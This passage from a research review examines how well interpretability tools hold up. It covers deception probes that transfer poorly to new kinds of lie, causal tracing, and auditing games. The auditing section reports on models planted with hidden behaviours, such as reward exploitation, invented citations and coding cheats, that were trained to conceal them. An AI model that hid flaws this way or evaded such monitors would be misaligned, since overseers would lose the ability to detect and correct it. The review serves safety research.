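Further training of the model may also affect a probe's performance. Probes trained on four types of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but 0.62 in the chat version. A developer who tests a probe at one stage of training would need to test it again at the next.

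The general directions were also worse for steering. Ying and colleagues steered a smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, on 1,024 factual questions, each with a right answer and a wrong answer of the same type. Directions specific to one domain raised the log of the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's by an average of 0.05, which is an increase of about 5% in the ratio. The general direction lowered the log by 0.07, which is a decrease of about 7% in the ratio.

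These effects are small, and steering mostly changed the model's confidence rather than its answers. The test also favoured some directions over others. All the questions were factual, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. Still, the direction that worked as a detector in the most domains was not the best at changing the model's answers.

### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

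Ying and colleagues could predict almost exactly how well a probe would transfer from its Mahalanobis cosine similarity to a probe trained on the new domain:

similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

Here w_A contains the weights of the probe under test, w_B contains the weights of the probe trained on the new domain, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the new domain's activations. The matrix shows how much each number in the activations varies and how the numbers vary together. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same inputs.

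Ordinary cosine similarity leaves out Σ. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look almost opposite. But if the two numbers in the activation are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 1, the Mahalanobis version is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83. The probes rank most inputs in much the same way because their weights differ only on the second number, which varies much less than the first.

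Across pairs of datasets, Mahalanobis similarity predicted the first probe's AUROC on the new domain with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying et al., June 2026) explains why the relationship is nearly linear.

Their proof assumes that the two classes are equally common and that the probe's scores follow a normal curve within each class. Let s be the gap between the two classes' average scores, divided by the standard deviation within the classes. Let z be the largest value of s that any linear probe could reach on the same data. Then, if the reference probe is the best possible one,

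AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

similarity = (s/z) × √((1 + z²/4)/(1 + s²/4))

where Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x. If z is large, the second formula is close to s/√(4 + s²), which gives these values:

| s | Similarity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Both quantities level off at similar rates as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives a nearly straight line. The approximation was very good in all the language-model data the researchers tested, because z was always above 20.

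They also found conditions that weaken the relationship. When they built the reference probes from a difference of averages, R² fell to 0.79. In simulations, it fell to 0.67 when the classes were hard to separate, and to 0.84 when the datasets had different and sometimes very unequal class sizes. Classes are normally unequal for a monitor that looks for rare behaviour.

An R² of 0.98 explains why probes transfer when they do. But the reference probe needs labelled examples from the target domain, so a company can't use it to forecast performance on a kind of lie for which it has no examples. The June paper suggests that researchers might find the reference direction without labels, but leaves this to future work.

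### Forecasting what a model will do

Some researchers try to predict the model's own behaviour. Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well, so a model could check either that the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal or that the brackets were properly nested.

| String | Equal numbers | Properly nested | Kind of string in the training data |
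|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | yes | yes | yes |
| ((() | no | no | yes |
| ))(( | yes | no | no |

All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the familiar kinds. But some accepted every string like the one in the last row, as the counting rule requires, while others rejected most of them. On these strings, eighteen models just checked whether the first bracket was an opening one, a shortcut that none of them used on familiar strings.

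Li and colleagues looked at the models' attention on familiar strings for signs of which models would follow the nesting rule on new ones. A string breaks the rule at any position where more brackets have closed than opened. In some models, an attention head treated these positions differently from the rest when the model was about to answer. Among models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the rule on the new strings. About a third of the models that followed the rule had no such head.

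When the researchers predicted the rule for held-out models, the presence of the head gave an AUROC of 0.85, and basic settings such as the number of layers gave 0.95. Looking inside the models was most useful when there was no record of others with the same combination of settings. The head then gave an AUROC of 0.73, compared with only 0.54 for the settings.

To test whether attention patterns caused models to follow the nesting rule, Li and colleagues ablated the patterns by making every head spread its attention evenly. Models with a head that always attended to the rule-breaking positions then followed the rule less, but models with a head whose attention depended on how the string ended followed it more. The second type of head was a sign that a model followed the rule, even though its attention pattern made the model follow it less.

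The ablation also had little effect on familiar strings, where accuracy fell by an average of 0.6%. The size of this effect was only weakly correlated (0.24) with the size of the effect on new strings. The effect of an ablation on familiar inputs was therefore a poor guide to its effect on new ones.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 79 models that turn English statements into questions. An attention pattern again predicted which rule a model would follow on new sentences, with an AUROC of 0.76, but ablating the heads that produced it had almost no effect. Both experiments needed many small models whose later behaviour the researchers could check, which a company with one large model does not have.

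In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that causal evidence helped predict whether a language model would answer correctly after a change such as a new language, extra typing errors or a different currency. Their best method starts with an algorithm that the model seems to use on familiar inputs and the part of the activation that holds one of the algorithm's variables. For each new input, the method copies that part into runs on other inputs and checks whether the outputs change as the algorithm requires. If they do, it predicts that the model's answer to the new input is correct.

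In one of their tasks, the model has to determine whether an item's price falls within a given range. On familiar prompts, an ordinary probe on the last token predicted the model's correctness with an AUROC of 0.955, better than the causal method's 0.907. When the currency format changed, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.627, while the causal method's fell only to 0.856. A builder who compared them only on familiar prompts would have chosen the probe, even though it was less reliable under the new format.

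The causal method did best on eight of the ten shifts. Finding the right part of the activation was not enough, because the score of a probe trained on that part also fell on the price task, from 0.955 to 0.693. The method has to check that the variable still plays its causal role.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether a standard causal score, interchange intervention accuracy, indicates how well part of a model's activation predicts whether the model will answer correctly. The score is the share of activation swaps that have the effect an algorithm predicts. On familiar inputs, higher scores went with better prediction, but the relationship disappeared as scores approached 100%. Some parts of the activation in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly.

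Huang and colleagues found that causal features tend to be better predictors, which is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that a feature can predict a behaviour without supporting it. The causal approach depends on knowing roughly how the model does the task. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, Huang and colleagues had only a very incomplete description of the model's algorithm, and they concluded that their methods were no better than the model's own confidence.

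### Finding a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it works to edit a fact in the part of the model that stores it. The test used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters.

They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", so the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. A large recovery suggests those layers carry the fact. Separately, they used the editing method ROME to write a false fact into one layer at a time.

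Edits did not work better where tracing had located the fact. In layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. Across layers, tracing alone explained 1.6% of the variation in edit success. The choice of layer explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

Those last figures exaggerate the contrast. ROME had an average success score above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing could have explained some of the remaining 41.5%, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

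Hase and colleagues suggest that causal tracing answers a different question from where to edit a model. They do not conclude that tracing is wrong. It can show which layers carry a fact in an ordinary run, but an edit elsewhere may override their contribution. The dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues found are one way this could happen.

A more precise account of the mechanism might still help with editing. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that causal tracing tends to pick out the components that extract an answer late and miss those that look the fact up, and that this makes the resulting edits less robust. If so, the fault lies partly with this kind of localisation, but a researcher still has to make the edit and test it to find out whether a more precise account helps.

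### Auditing models with planted flaws

An auditing game tests a tool under conditions closer to its intended use. Researchers train a flaw into a model, and auditors who don't know what the flaw is try to find it. Since the researchers know the answer, they can score the result.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game with a model that had a hidden tendency to exploit the measure of its success. Three of the four teams found this tendency. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the teams' success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. People can't play again once they know the answer, so later researchers replaced human auditors with AI agents.

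For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama-3.3-70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests. They planted the behaviours with either example conversations or invented documents that described the model behaving that way. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

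With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It used a second language model to write varied text openings, which the target model continued. Tools that used the model's activations helped on some models and hurt on others. The table shows their average effect on the success rate, in percentage points, compared with chat alone.

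| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Weaker training against confession | Stronger training against confession |
|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Example conversations | about 0 | −3.8 |

Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the models, all with the weaker training, which may partly explain why the tools did better on models trained that way. Someone who tested the tools only on models in the top left cell would have expected them to help everywhere.

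The study also found that tools that did well in standalone tests did not always help the agent. In a model that cheated on programming problems, sparse autoencoders revealed features about the problems' input and output formats. The agent saw these features but asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Other tools misled the agent. For example, steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

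Some tools did help the agent. For one set of models, it found a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, but in eight with sparse autoencoder features. It had not known what concept to look for, and comparisons with simple probes leave out this kind of use. The agent found the bias in 14 attempts with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two tools that don't use activations.

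### Why planted flaws may be too easy to find

Model organisms may also make interpretability tools look better than they are. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, which they took from other researchers or trained themselves with the same methods. They ran each model and its original version on unrelated web text and compared the activations on the first five tokens.

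The average difference revealed what the training had been about. For a model trained on false advice about baking cakes, the difference was associated with words such as "culinary". When the researchers added the difference to the model's activations, the model began to answer unrelated requests by writing about recipes. An agent with these results identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

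Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. Every training example concerned the same subject, so the model learned to represent that subject all the time. Broad training of the kind that produces a chat assistant left few traces or none. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, and when there was as much unrelated text as original text, the agents no longer reliably identified the subject. In some models, the mixing also weakened the planted belief.

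This may help explain the AuditBench results. Half of the example conversations in that study were ordinary, which would tend to weaken the trace, and the tools that used activations gave no benefit on those models. But the models also differed in other ways, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

A good result on model organisms is therefore evidence only that a tool can find flaws planted in a similar way. Evidence from flaws that arise in ordinary training is more valuable but harder to get. In one case, Anthropic traced a flaw to faulty training data after the output of its natural language autoencoders suggested the cause. A single success like this doesn't show how many flaws the tool missed.

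### Matching the test to the use

No score in these studies predicted success in every use. The table matches each use of an interpretability tool to the claim it depends on and the most direct test of that claim. The last column lists steps that still rely on inference.

| Use | Claim it needs | Test that bears on it | What studies have shown | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The tool flags real cases in new material, with few enough false alarms | Kinds of data absent from training, scored at the threshold the company will use | Probes can pass several shifted tests and still miss another type of lie (Ying and colleagues) | Good results on the available datasets will extend to the next kind of deception |
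| Steering or editing | A particular change has the desired effect and little other effect | Making the change and measuring the results on varied prompts | Causal tracing said almost nothing about where edits would succeed (Hase and colleagues) | The change will keep working on prompts of a different kind |
| Auditing | The tool helps an investigator find an unknown flaw | Blind audits of models with flaws planted in several ways, compared with audits without the tool | Useful output does not always lead to a better audit (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Success with planted flaws will carry over to flaws from ordinary training |
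| Explaining | The model produces the behaviour in the way described | Several kinds of intervention, with stated assumptions, and predictions about new inputs | Checking a causal variable predicted correctness best on eight of ten shifts (Huang and colleagues), but a pattern can also predict behaviour without supporting it (Li and colleagues) | Mechanisms found in simple tasks will account for behaviour in complex ones |
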